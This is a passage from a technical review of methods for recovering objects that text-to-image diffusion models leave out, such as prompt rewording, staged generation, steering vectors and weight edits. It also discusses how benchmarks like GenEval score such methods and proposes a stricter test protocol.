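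Rewording also works through the prompt alone. Chang and colleagues automated it with Patcher, which uses a language model to suggest visible features of the neglected object and searches a dictionary for more specific nouns. For three-object prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Patcher raised the share of correct images from 14.0% to 48.2%. Its successful repairs took 2.3 attempts on average, so some of the gain may come from making more than one image. But the choice of words also seems to matter, because a simpler system, in which a language model rewrote the prompt without this guidance, reached only 30.1% even though its successful repairs took 5.7 attempts. Patcher uses the image model's attention scores to guide its search, but a person can reword a prompt without access to the network.

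An operator can also generate the objects in stages, so that they don't all compete at once. Wang and Lin leave one object out of the first image and add it in a second run. The second run protects the patches that received the most attention for the existing objects. At every step, it replaces them with the same patches from the first image, noised to match that step, so only the remaining area can change. It also adjusts the noisy image to move attention for the new object into that area.

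Choosing the last object at random sometimes did worse than plain SDXL. Wang and Lin prefer a split in which the first objects' attention maps overlap little and the last object's attention falls in the free area. In a test with six objects, their method succeeded 35.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% for Attend-and-Excite. But it took three to six times as long, and the added object was sometimes incomplete or in an odd place. The study doesn't compare the method with generating several ordinary images in the same amount of time and keeping the best. Generating in stages makes most sense when the first picture is worth keeping and needs one more object.

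For a concept that a model draws badly in general, changing the weights may be more practical than steering every image. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, looked for weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that make a concept less likely. They used five example images to measure how well the model predicts the concept, J, and estimated the contribution of each weight w as w·∂J/∂w. A negative value suggests that setting the weight to zero would help. Zeroing the most negative weights raised the share of images that a classifier recognised as a cassette player from 7.2% to 27.6%, and as a chain saw from 69.0% to 98.2%. Accuracy on the other objects fell by up to about 4 percentage points. The prompts asked for one object at a time, so the test doesn't show whether the method also prevents omissions from longer lists. The edit also affects every later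 image unless the operator restores the original weights.

### Choosing a method

It is usually best to start with the suitable method that needs the fewest resources. The table is for models that can draw the concept at least occasionally.

| What is missing | Access and data | Method to try |
|---|---|---|
| An object that appears in some attempts | The prompt and finished images | Generate with new seeds and keep a complete image |
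| An object that most attempts leave out | The prompt | Add a visible feature or use a more specific noun |
| One object from an otherwise good picture | A U-Net model's attention maps and gradients, and time for a second run | Generate the object in a separate stage |
| Named objects or attributes, with different omissions from prompt to prompt | The running network and a vision-language model | Delta-K |
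| Named objects, for many prompts on one model | The running network and several hundred labelled examples | OSI |
| Close agreement with prompts in general | The weights, about 10,000 captioned images and some training | TACA |
| The right colour or material on an object already in the picture | The running network, a trained sparse autoencoder and an outline of the object | A direction found with D-Scope |
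| An unprompted concept | Control over the final prompt | Add the concept to the prompt |
| An unprompted concept that added words don't bring out reliably | The running network and pairs of prompts | CASteer for models with cross-attention, SHIFT for FLUX.1 |
| A concept that no wording brings out | The weights and example images | Optimise a vector with the weights frozen |
| One kind of object that the model usually draws badly | The weights and about five example images | Set the weights that suppress it to zero |

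## Applying one fixed shift to every prompt

Delta-K computes a new vector for each set of missing concepts, and OSI has to find the words for the requested objects before it can shift their keys. Meral and colleagues instead added the same vectors to an image model for every prompt, token and sample of starting noise, and measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning this reproduced.

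In reinforcement learning, a model generates images, an automatic judge gives each one a score called the reward, and training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring images more likely. The method needs a way to score the model's images, but no example images.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied this to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *Flow-GRPO*. For each training prompt, the model drew a group of images, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A penalty kept the new model close to the original. In one version, the object detector behind GenEval scored the images by checking whether the requested objects were present in the right number, colours and positions. The researchers generated training prompts from GenEval's templates and removed any that also appear in the test. The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Success on two-object prompts rose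 from 78% to 99%, and on position prompts, such as a bench left of a bear, from 24% to 99%.

Training produces a LoRA, a compact set of changes to the weights, with 18.8 million numbers. The effect of these changes depends on the activation they are applied to, so they shift each token of each prompt differently. This seems necessary for drawing the right objects, which change with every prompt, and Meral and colleagues tested whether it is.

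### Matching the tuned model's velocity

Their vectors are added to the activations of the frozen original model after each layer, with one vector shared by all image tokens and another by all text tokens. The two computations of classifier-free guidance, with and without the prompt, also have separate vectors, as do the sampling steps above and below a noise level of 0.75. The 188 vectors contain 288,768 numbers in total, 1.5% as many as the LoRA.

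To fit them, the researchers take a finished image x_0 from the tuned model, mix it with noise, and give the result x_t to both models. Then they adjust the vectors s to minimise

L(s) = E‖v_s(x_t, t, y) − v_RL(x_t, t, y)‖².

Here y is the prompt, v_s is the velocity the frozen model predicts with the vectors added, and v_RL is the tuned model's velocity. The reward doesn't appear in the formula. For the GenEval model, the whole procedure took 6.9 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

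SHIFT and CASteer get their vectors more simply, by averaging differences in activations. Meral and colleagues tried this with the tuned and original models, running both on the same noisy images. The averaged vectors recovered only 12.2% of the tuned model's gain on GenEval, while the fitted vectors recovered 95.9%.

If the later layers responded to a shift in the same linear way for every token, the average change would be the best constant shift. But in a real network, the same shift can affect one token greatly and another hardly at all. As an invented example, suppose training raises an activation by 1 in half the tokens and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Each unit of activation changes the velocity by 10 in the first half, but only by 1 in the second. The average change is 0, so applying it would do nothing. Minimising the squared error in the velocity instead gives a shift of 0.98,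 because errors in the first half affect the velocity much more.

Meral and colleagues examined why averaging failed for two other tuned models. One had learned from PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. Its averaged vectors pointed roughly the right way but were too short, and lengthening them raised their share of the gain from 61% to 79%. The other had learned to render text correctly. Its averaged vectors had the wrong direction, because the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to them kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain. The paper has no such breakdown for GenEval, where averaging did worst.

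The fitted vectors aren't unique, either. For text rendering, fits from two starting points reached nearly the same gain, but the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was only 0.33. Reading a meaning into any one of them would therefore be risky.

### How much a constant recovers

The experiment covered six tuned image models, four based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two on FLUX.1-dev. They were trained with different rewards, and for one model, training changed all the weights. The fixed vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of each model's gain in reward.

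The GenEval model matters most for missing concepts. To see whether the result held on difficult prompts, the researchers generated four images per prompt, each from a different noise sample. They selected prompts where the original model had failed on three of the images, then scored the fourth. This avoids mistaking bad luck for difficulty, since the scored image wasn't used to select the prompt. On the 146 selected prompts, the original model succeeded 14.9% of the time. The tuned model scored 0.641 higher, which would put its success rate at about 79%. The vectors recovered 97.7% of that gain, which would put their success rate at about 78%.

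The vectors also repair mostly the same images as the tuned model. In 641 cases, the original model failed and the tuned model succeeded with the same prompt and noise. The steered model succeeded in 91.4% of these cases, almost matching the 93.3% that the tuned model achieved when it started from a different noise sample. The averaged vectors succeeded in only 30.1%.

Letting the shift depend on the input brought no measurable benefit at this parameter count. A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors, fitted the same way, recovered 93.4% of the GenEval gain. A fixed addition to the prompt is a poor substitute for the shift. Meral and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single learned prompt token recovered 7% to 32% of the gains of models trained with Flow-GRPO.

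GenEval averages over six kinds of prompt, and the paper doesn't break down the vectors' result by kind, but the scores of Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Position prompts account for about 40% of the tuned model's total gain, and two-object prompts for only about 11%. If the vectors don't beat the tuned model on any of the six kinds, recovering 95.9% of the total gain means they recover at least about 90% of the gain on position prompts and at least 63% on two-object prompts. The evidence that the vectors work is therefore firmer for wrong layouts than for missing objects.

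The tuned model's advantage arises early in sampling, when the layout forms. Bhatnagar took 33 prompts with a large gain and had one model start each image and the other finish it. When the tuned model ran only the first 8 of 40 steps, 89% of the gain remained. Half of the gain was present after three or four steps, at a noise level of 0.97. The vectors for text rendering and preference also have most of their effect in the early steps. For GenEval, Meral and colleagues don't report the early and late halves of sampling separately.

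### Why a constant can act differently on each prompt

The vectors carry no information about the prompt, so anything specific to a bowl has to come from the prompt and the frozen weights. Meral and colleagues show how joint attention can combine the two. An image patch divides its attention between text tokens and image tokens. Let m be the share that goes to the text. If every text key moves by the same vector δ_k, the new share m' satisfies

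m'/(1−m') = m/(1−m) · e^(q·δ_k/√d),

where q is the patch's query. Suppose a patch gives 20% of its attention to the text, so that m/(1−m) is 0.25. If q·δ_k/√d equals 1, this ratio grows by a factor of 2.72 to 0.68, and the text's share rises to 40%. For another patch, whose query gives −0.5, the share falls from 20% to 13%. The shift is the same for both, but its effect depends on the query, and the query depends on the picture and the prompt.

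The shift doesn't change how a patch divides its attention among the words. In the earlier strawberry example, "bowl" still gets 12% of the attention given to the two words. But if the text's total share goes from 20% to 40%, the bowl's share of all attention doubles from 2.4% to about 4.9%.

What the patch receives changes too. Write o_txt for the weighted average of the text tokens' values, o_img for that of the image tokens, and δ_v for any shift that all text values share. The output o of the attention head then changes by

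o' − o = (m' − m)(o_txt − o_img) + m'·δ_v.

The same constant can push the pictures for two prompts in opposite directions. For example, with a single number, no δ_v and an image average of 1, raising the text's share from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the output from 1.4 to 1.8 if the text average is 3. For a prompt with a text average of −1, the same change lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.2.

In this idealised case the shift resembles TACA, which also strengthens the text as a whole. But the formula is exact only if all text keys move by the same amount. Stable Diffusion 3.5 normalises activations before attention, so adding a vector to every token generally moves some keys more than others, and a neglected word could still gain attention relative to its neighbours. The paper doesn't report how the attention shares change in the steered model.

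The theory does pass one test, which Meral and colleagues ran with 128 prompts on Wan2.1, a video model with cross-attention. In cross-attention, patches attend only to text, so adding the same shift to every text key multiplies all of a patch's attention weights by the same factor before normalization, and normalization cancels it. Adding a constant only to the input from which each layer computes its text keys recovered none of the gain in a preference score. Adding a constant to the layer's whole text input, which also reaches the values, recovered all of it.

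A second experiment, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tested whether the effect passes from the text tokens to the image. The researchers ran the steered model but gave the image patches the text keys and values that the unsteered model computes for the same noisy image. This left only 20.5% of the gain in text rendering and 10.5% of the gain in preference. In one example, clean lettering on a stone tablet became garbled again, as it was in the original model's image. The same replacement in the tuned models left 26.4% and 24.5% of their gains, so training and steering seem to affect the image by the same route. Undoing the changes in what text tokens receive from the image left at least 84.4% of the gain in all four cases.

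In the reverse test, the text-rendering model received the original model's text keys and values, plus the fitted text-rendering vectors, in place of its own. It kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with 44.0% when the preference vectors were used instead. The vectors therefore carry something specific to the skill, beyond a general boost to the text.

The paper and its appendix don't report these replacement tests for the GenEval model. Missing objects may well return by the same route, since the prompt has to affect the image somehow, but the evidence comes from lettering and preference scores.

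### New subjects need more than a constant

Fixed vectors do less well when training has taught the model something it couldn't draw before. DreamBooth is a method for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures. Meral and colleagues invented six people, trained a DreamBooth LoRA of FLUX.1-dev on ten images of each, and fitted steering vectors to the result. They measured likeness with a face-recognition model. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the DreamBooth LoRA's gain in likeness. A smaller LoRA, with as many parameters as the vectors, recovered 81% to 91% and did better than the vectors for all six people.

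Four publicly available DreamBooth models gave a similar result. The vectors reached 73% to 95% of the gain in similarity to the subject, while the small LoRA reached 94% to 100%. Steered pictures had the subject's general look but lost details such as the painted face of a toy cat or the thorns on a cactus character.

Meral and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards what it can already compute, while a new subject requires new computation. The contrast supports this view, but it is only a difference of degree. A fixed vector still recovered 68% of the likeness of a person who doesn't exist, which is a lot for a constant shift. Fixed vectors can evidently store some new content, so a high recovery rate doesn't by itself prove that the original model already had the ability.

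This objection is weaker for GenEval. The same numbers can describe a face in every picture, but the GenEval vectors have to help with a bowl in one prompt and a giraffe in the next. They can't add a bowl to every image, so the frozen model must determine which object appears and most of what it looks like.

### Was the ability there before?

If a fixed shift can bring back missing objects, the model may already be able to draw them but fail to use that ability, as with the hidden capabilities in toy models. Comparing the tuned model with the original supports this explanation for missing objects but complicates it for positions.

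In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) generated 32 images per GenEval prompt with both the original and the tuned model. They counted an image as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object. On two-object prompts, 50% of the original model's images were correct, compared with 95% of the tuned model's. But the original model drew at least one correct image for 99% of these prompts, and with ten tries it was as likely to produce a correct image as the tuned model was with one. So training made the model succeed more often on prompts it could already get right.

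On position prompts, by contrast, the original model was right in 16% of images and the tuned model in 94%. Even with 128 tries per prompt, the original model solved only 89% of the prompts. For 31 of the 100 prompts, it had no correct image in its first 32 tries. The tuned model got these right 93% of the time, about as often as it did the prompts that the original model sometimes got right. Zhang and Liu call this "unlocking" and treat it as something that training added, because choosing among the original model's images can't reproduce it.

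In those 31 prompts, arranging the objects was a bigger obstacle than drawing them. Over 128 images per prompt, the original model drew both objects in 28% of images, but arranged them as asked in only 5% of those. The tuned model got the arrangement right in 98%. Zhang and Liu describe the fault as a bias toward a particular layout.

Their result seems to contradict that of Meral and colleagues because the two studies test ability differently. Sampling shows what the model draws unaided, while steering shows what its weights can produce with help. If the vectors recover about 90% of the gain on position prompts, as the estimate from the overall score suggests, the frozen weights can nearly always distinguish "left of" from "right of". The distinction must come from the weights because the vectors are the same for both requests, and always drawing the objects side by side in a fixed order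 would satisfy only half of such prompts. By this reasoning, many failures that persist through 128 attempts are also failures to access an ability the model already has.

Some failures remain after training. When asked for a purple bear, both the original and the tuned model draw a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear. A version trained without the penalty for departing from the original model draws the animal. Zhang and Liu conclude that the penalty preserved the original model's interpretation of the prompt. The original model could already draw something purple and bear-like, so the failure lies in how it interprets the prompt.

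### What the fitted vectors leave open

The vectors compress the results of training a model on prompts that used GenEval's templates, with a reward from GenEval's detector. For GenEval, Meral and colleagues tested the vectors only on GenEval prompts. The tuned model also improved on objects and prompts outside its training. Liu and colleagues trained a version on 60 kinds of object, and its score on 20 others rose from 0.64 to 0.90. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, the main GenEval model's score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.285 to 0.545, though its score for textures fell slightly. It is unknown whether the fixed vectors also help on other kinds of prompt.

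The judge's scores may also be too high for both models. Bhatnagar found that, among images people had already approved, a detector like the one in the reward passed 89.7% of the tuned model's images but only 78.9% of the original model's best images. Part of the GenEval gain may therefore come from a style that the detector is more likely to pass. Vectors fitted to the tuned model would reproduce this style along with the real improvement, much as the preference vectors reproduce their model's loss of colour and diversity.

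Finding such vectors this way also takes a lot of computation. Fitting them takes 6.9 hours, but the tuned model has to be trained first, and Bhatnagar cites an estimate of about 2,000 hours on a graphics processor for the GenEval version. An operator who has that model can use it directly, since its changes can be merged into the weights and then add no computation per image. The vectors are mainly useful for saving storage and for studying what the training did.

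Reinforcement learning can also find a good constant directly, without a tuned model. Meral and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO on the frozen network, training only the vectors and starting them from zero. These vectors reached 104.6% of the tuned model's gain in text rendering and 103.6% of its gain in preference. This method still needs a reward and a long search (183 hours for text and 123 for preference on a newer processor), and the researchers didn't try it with the GenEval reward.

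Zhang and Liu's controlled training runs give another reason to doubt that one constant could repair omissions of any object. They trained only on position prompts, with 60 kinds of object, and tracked the prompts that the original model had never solved. After 78,000 images, the success rate on these prompts was 45% when both objects had appeared in training and 14% when neither had. The model seems to have learned the skill object by object, at least at first, whereas a general instruction to respect positions should have helped all objects equally. Meral and colleagues took their vectors from a model that was trained on all the kinds of object in the test. One could measure how much of the constant is general by fitting the vectors to a model trained on 60 kinds, using prompts with only those objects, and then testing them on the other 20.

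## Testing on difficult prompts

A steering method has recovered a concept if the concept appears in more images with steering than without it, and nothing but the steering explains the difference. Researchers usually measure this on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the images. Checking thousands of images by hand takes too long, so another AI model usually scores them, and its mistakes affect the results.

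### Prompts and scoring rules

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is one of the most popular benchmarks for image generators. It has 553 prompts, made from templates and divided into six groups. The 99 two-object prompts all have the form "a photo of a car and a book", with nouns from the 80 everyday categories of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other groups cover single objects, two to four copies of an object, colours, relative positions, and pairs of objects in different colours.

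Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO photographs, then searches each image. A two-object image passes only if the detector finds both objects with a confidence above 0.3. The score is the share of images that pass. When Ghosh and colleagues introduced the benchmark, its results matched human annotators' judgments 83% of the time over 1,200 images, while pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time.

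Baek and colleagues extended the two-object template to lists of three to six objects, such as "a photo of a cat, a dog, and a frisbee". An image succeeds only if every listed object appears. They don't specify how they checked the images for these longer lists, but they probably used GenEval's detector.

Baek and colleagues describe the lists as random draws from GenEval's nouns, but two of their four examples don't look random. One has six kitchen items, and the other has three vehicles, a traffic light and a stop sign. COCO has only seven such kitchen items, so six randomly drawn nouns would all be kitchen items about once in 43 million lists. The examples may only be illustrations, but if the test lists also follow themes, they pose a different problem from random ones, because objects that belong together fit more easily into one scene.

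T2I-CompBench has 6,000 prompts about attributes (colour, shape and texture), relations between objects, and complex scenes. Many are freely worded and might involve a square table or a runner at a finish line. Some describe hardly anything visible, such as one about the "complex flavors of the aged wine", which *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites as ambiguous. According to that paper, T2I-CompBench scores images using object detectors and models that rate how well an image matches a text. A score of 0.58 therefore doesn't mean that 58% of the images are correct.

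ConceptMix makes prompts harder by combining more elements in each one. Wang and colleagues report an average score for prompts with five, six and seven elements. They don't name the judge, but they attribute the low scores to the difficulty of keeping all the elements, which suggests that an image has to get every one right.

### How much steering improves the scores

The table shows the share of images that contained every object on the list, as measured by Baek and colleagues. TACA and PLADIS, included for comparison, adjust attention without using an omission signal.

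| Model and method | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unsteered | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| FLUX.1-dev with TACA | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev with PLADIS | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev with OSI | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, unsteered | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
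| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with TACA | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with OSI | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

On FLUX.1-dev, the three methods score similarly for two and three objects. For six objects, OSI more than doubles the score, while TACA and PLADIS add only two points. OSI's advantage is smaller on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where TACA scores slightly higher for five objects.

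Some of the figures are probably off by several points. With OSI, FLUX.1-dev scores 0.40 for both five and six objects, although six should be harder. If each of the 99 two-object prompts produced one image, the 95% interval around 0.81 would be about 0.73 to 0.89.

OSI also improves attribute scores on T2I-CompBench. On FLUX.1-dev, it raises the texture score from 0.642 to 0.704, a slightly smaller gain than for shape, but the colour score only from 0.792 to 0.801. TACA and PLADIS change each of these scores by less than 0.02. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OSI raises the scores by 0.030 for shape, 0.018 for texture and 0.009 for colour, though TACA does better on colour.

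Baek and colleagues also cite the prompts about actions as evidence that OSI works on objects outside its labelled data. That evidence is weak, because the score rose only from 0.3069 to 0.3083. Every model and method in their paper and in Wang and colleagues' paper scores between 0.306 and 0.334 on these prompts, so the measure barely distinguishes old models from new ones.

Wang and colleagues' Delta-K, which strengthens only the missing concepts, raised all six T2I-CompBench scores on both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The average rose from 0.404 to 0.448 on SDXL and from 0.502 to 0.536 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The largest gain was for texture on SDXL, from 0.528 to 0.622. The paper's table lists this gain as 0.1169, but the scores in it differ by 0.0939. Delta-K also raised SDXL's score on GenEval's two-object prompts from 0.74 to 0.79.

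Other recent methods do almost as well as Delta-K. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DOS averages 0.5355 on T2I-CompBench, compared with 0.5358 for Delta-K. On SDXL, Self-Cross, a method for keeping similar objects apart, averages 0.4476, compared with 0.4480 for Delta-K. Each lead is about 1% of Delta-K's improvement over the unsteered model, and the paper has no error bars. The results are good evidence that Delta-K improves on the unsteered model, but not that it beats DOS or Self-Cross.

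On the hardest ConceptMix prompts, all of these methods usually fail. Delta-K scores 0.0837 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, just ahead of Self-Cross at 0.0831. On SDXL, its score of 0.0267 is second to Detail++'s 0.0270. Wang and colleagues give no unsteered score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on these prompts. On FLUX.1-dev, Delta-K raised the unsteered score from 0.07 to 0.09 for prompts with five elements and from 0.03 to 0.04 for those with six, but did not raise it for those with seven.

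Comparing scores across the OSI and Delta-K papers is not a reliable way to rank the two methods. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without steering scores 0.582 for shape in one paper and 0.556 in the other, a gap nearly as large as OSI's gain for shape on this model. The gap may come from small differences in set-up, such as the number of sampling steps, which was 30 in one paper and 28 in the other.

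### Why longer lists fail so often

A longer list gives a model more chances to leave something out, so some decline is inevitable. To test whether this explains the whole decline, suppose each object appears independently with probability p, so that a list of n objects is complete with probability pⁿ. FLUX.1-dev completes 81% of two-object prompts, which gives p = √0.81 = 0.9. It would then complete 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of six-object prompts, but it actually completes 18%.

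| Objects | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with p = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Observed | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

Dependence between failures can't fully explain the gap. If the six objects were split into three pairs and each pair were still complete in 81% of images, each pair would fail in 19%. At most 57% of images (3 × 19%) would then be missing an object, and at least 43% would be complete. Only 18% are, so pairs must fail more often when they are part of a longer list. Each additional object makes the others harder to draw, or at least harder for the judge to find.

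Detector mistakes could account for some of this, because objects in a crowded picture are smaller and overlap more. But to explain the whole drop from 0.53 to 0.18, the detector would have to miss about one object in six beyond those it already misses in two-object images. That seems a lot for everyday objects, but only people looking at the images could rule it out.

Steering reduces the crowding problem but doesn't remove it. With OSI, FLUX.1-dev completes 92% of two-object prompts. By the same argument about pairs, it should complete at least 76% of six-object prompts, but it completes only 40%. OSI's directions come entirely from two-object images, so they may capture what goes wrong with two objects better than what goes wrong with six.

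Objects may be competing for space as well as for attention. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) models a similar problem, in which a generator draws too few copies of one object. In its model, the copies compete for a limited number of distinguishable regions in the image. The shortfall at first grows almost with the square of the number requested, because the number of possible collisions does. Six different objects form 15 pairs. If each pair had an independent 19% chance of a collision that removed an object, only 0.81¹⁵, or 4%, of six-object images would be complete. For FLUX.1-dev, 18% are complete, which is between this and the 53% expected without competition.

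The choice of objects also matters. Wang and Lin took their lists from objects that appear together in real photographs. SDXL completed 40.8% of lists with four objects, 29.0% with five and 19.2% with six. SDXL is older than FLUX.1-dev and does worse on two-object prompts, but it matches FLUX.1-dev's score for six objects. Familiar combinations may have helped SDXL, but Wang and Lin also used a different detector, YOLOv11, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

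### Weaknesses in the tests

According to Ghosh and colleagues, GenEval's score for two-object prompts depends only on whether both kinds of object are present. Only the counting prompts require an exact number, so a picture of one strawberry and five bowls would pass as "a strawberry and a bowl". Baek and colleagues report that OSI sometimes causes over-generation, meaning that steering produces more instances of a concept than the prompt asks for, and the two-object score doesn't penalise this.

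A stricter scoring rule can lower the score considerably. On two-object prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 78% in Liu and colleagues' tests, but only 50% under Zhang and Liu's exact-count rule. Other differences between the studies may contribute to this gap, which is more than twice OSI's gain on two-object prompts. A steering method could raise the usual score while lowering the strict one.

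GenEval's detector has also become less accurate as image generators have changed, which Kamath and colleagues call benchmark drift. They had people judge GenEval images from eight models, with three annotators for each image. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, the automatic score was 44.8% and the human score was 42.5%. For FLUX.1-dev, the figures were 62.9% and 73.1%, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, 75.4% and 93.1%. In one example, a model correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, but the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird because it had been trained on photographs in which toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or in people's hands.

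A high score therefore leaves little room to measure further progress, because many of the remaining failures are the judge's errors. *EPIC* (2026), which describes another method for following complex prompts, includes a check of 227 images that had failed GenEval. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose AI model, judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 is also an automated judge, but its result points in the same direction as the human results.

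Judging errors are a particular problem when the judge was also used to build the method. Mask2Former labelled OSI's data with GenEval's confidence thresholds, and Baek and colleagues tuned OSI on GenEval's two-object prompts. If Mask2Former and BLIP-VQA both failed to detect a bowl in a picture, its key was included in the average for absent objects. The resulting direction could partly steer towards bowls that are large, typical and easy to detect.

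Nobody has measured this bias for OSI, but Bhatnagar's results for reinforcement learning suggest how large it could be. The detector in that study passed correct images from the trained model a relative 14% more often than correct images from the original. The same increase would raise the two-object score from 0.81 to 0.92, which is OSI's entire gain, even if the images contained no more of the requested objects. It would not explain the six-object result, because applying it once for each of the three pairs would raise the score from 0.18 to only about 0.26, well short of 0.40.

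T2I-CompBench is a partial check because it uses different prompts and doesn't rely on GenEval's scoring rule. But it may not be independent, because its judges are the same general kinds of models as Mask2Former and BLIP-VQA. The shape and texture scores would be more convincing if a judge that wasn't used in the labelling confirmed them.

The prompts are also narrow. OSI's labelled data and its object tests use the same template and the same 80 nouns. Baek and colleagues describe their data as an expansion of GenEval's two-object set, so it may include some of GenEval's test pairs. The longer lists are new combinations of mostly familiar objects. Success on "a photo of a cup, a fork and a knife" is weak evidence that a method can handle a paragraph describing a workshop full of unusual tools.

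Kamath and colleagues addressed several of these problems in a revised benchmark, GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts each combine three to ten elements, as in "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", and half of its 40 kinds of object come from outside COCO. A vision-language model answers one question about each element, and Soft-TIFA, the scoring method, uses the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The arithmetic mean of these probabilities estimates the share of correct elements. The geometric mean estimates whether the whole image is right, because one value near zero lowers it sharply. When FLUX.1-dev drew the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows but got the other five elements right, the arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

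Soft-TIFA also separates correct images from incorrect ones well, with an AUC of 0.945 against human judgements. It is less reliable for actions, such as one animal chasing another, where the leading models averaged 31.4% under Soft-TIFA but 65.0% when people judged the images. GenEval 2 prompts contain at most three different kinds of object, so they cannot replace the six-object lists.

### Omission in current models

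FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium date from 2024, and newer models rarely omit an object named in a short prompt. On GenEval 2, human annotators found 99% of the requested kinds of object in images from Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, compared with 88% for FLUX.1-dev. But only 27% of Qwen-Image's images and 31% of Gemini's matched the entire prompt. Most of the remaining errors involved numbers, positions and actions.

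Omissions return when the scene is crowded. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced T2I-CoReBench, which includes prompts with about 25 objects or figures each. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, answers a yes-or-no question about each item, and the score is the share of items that are correct. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists scores of 81.4% for Qwen-Image and 84.1% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The benchmark's website lists 90.0% for Google's Imagen 4 Ultra. At 90%, an average picture has two or three of its 25 items wrong, and if the errors were independent, only 7% of the pictures would be complete.

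Those models are from 2025. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) found in *GenOlympiad* that the strongest models of 2026 still struggle with exact requirements. Their 801 prompts include one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131 and one for a compass needle that points towards the setting sun. Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator in the test, met every requirement in 23.9% of the tasks. Seedream 5.0 Pro managed 15.1%, GPT-Image-2.5 14.9% and FLUX.1-dev 3.5%. The language model GPT-6 Astra reached 40.5% by writing programs that drew the pictures, but the results were less attractive.

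Counting also remains difficult. Wadhwa and colleagues asked five commercial systems, two open models and two specialised counting methods for up to 100 copies of an object. Accuracy fell sharply as the number rose, and every system was weak above 50. Neither this test nor *GenOlympiad* measures how often the newest models omit something from a plain list of different objects. OSI's improvement on six-object prompts may not carry over to these models, because they may already omit few objects from lists of that length.

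Rewriting the prompt is a strong alternative to steering, even for older models. When Kamath and colleagues gave FLUX.1-dev longer, more descriptive versions of the GenEval prompts, its human-rated score rose from 73.1% to 95.3%. In tests by Hu and colleagues, rewriting by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's score from 14.9% to 33.0%, but a specialised rewriting model made almost no difference. Baek and colleagues compared OSI only with TACA and PLADIS, so it is unclear how much OSI would add to a well-written prompt.

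### A test protocol

A better test of a steering method could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the steering strength, heads and steps on a separate set of prompts, and leave them unchanged for the test. The test prompts should include lists of two to ten objects, both random and realistic combinations, and ordinary sentences as well as templates.

2. Hold out some objects when computing the direction. For instance, a researcher could use 60 of COCO's categories for the labelled data and the other 20 for the test, then add objects from outside COCO, such as the trumpets and croissants in GenEval 2. A score that falls sharply on the held-out objects would suggest that the direction is less general than it seemed.

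3. Generate each image with and without steering from the same starting noise. This shows how many images steering repairs and how many it breaks. Suppose that 72 of 400 images are complete without steering, and that steering repairs 100 of the others but breaks 12 of the 72. The success rate rises from 18% to 40%, with a 95% interval for the gain of about 17 to 27 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would widen the interval to between 16 and 28 points.

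4. Run the same prompts and noise with the direction reversed and with several random directions of exactly the same length. The random directions show how much any disturbance of that size would help. To distinguish success rates of 30% and 40% reliably, a researcher needs about 350 images for each direction, or somewhat fewer with matched noise.

5. Include the cheap alternatives. One is a rewritten prompt, with and without steering. Another is to spend the same computing time on extra attempts and keep the best image, using one judge to choose it and another to score it.

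6. Score the images with a judge that had no part in labelling the data or choosing the settings. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) offers a useful model. It scores images with GenEval 2's usual judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and again with an independent one, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. The questions should cover the number of each object as well as its presence, so that over-generation counts as an error.

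7. Have people check a random sample of passes and failures from every condition, without knowing which images are steered. Their answers can correct the automatic score. As an invented example, suppose the detector passes 81% of unsteered images and 92% of steered ones. If people confirm 98% of the passes and also accept 40% of the failures, the corrected rates are 87% and 93%. The gain then shrinks from 11 points to about 6.

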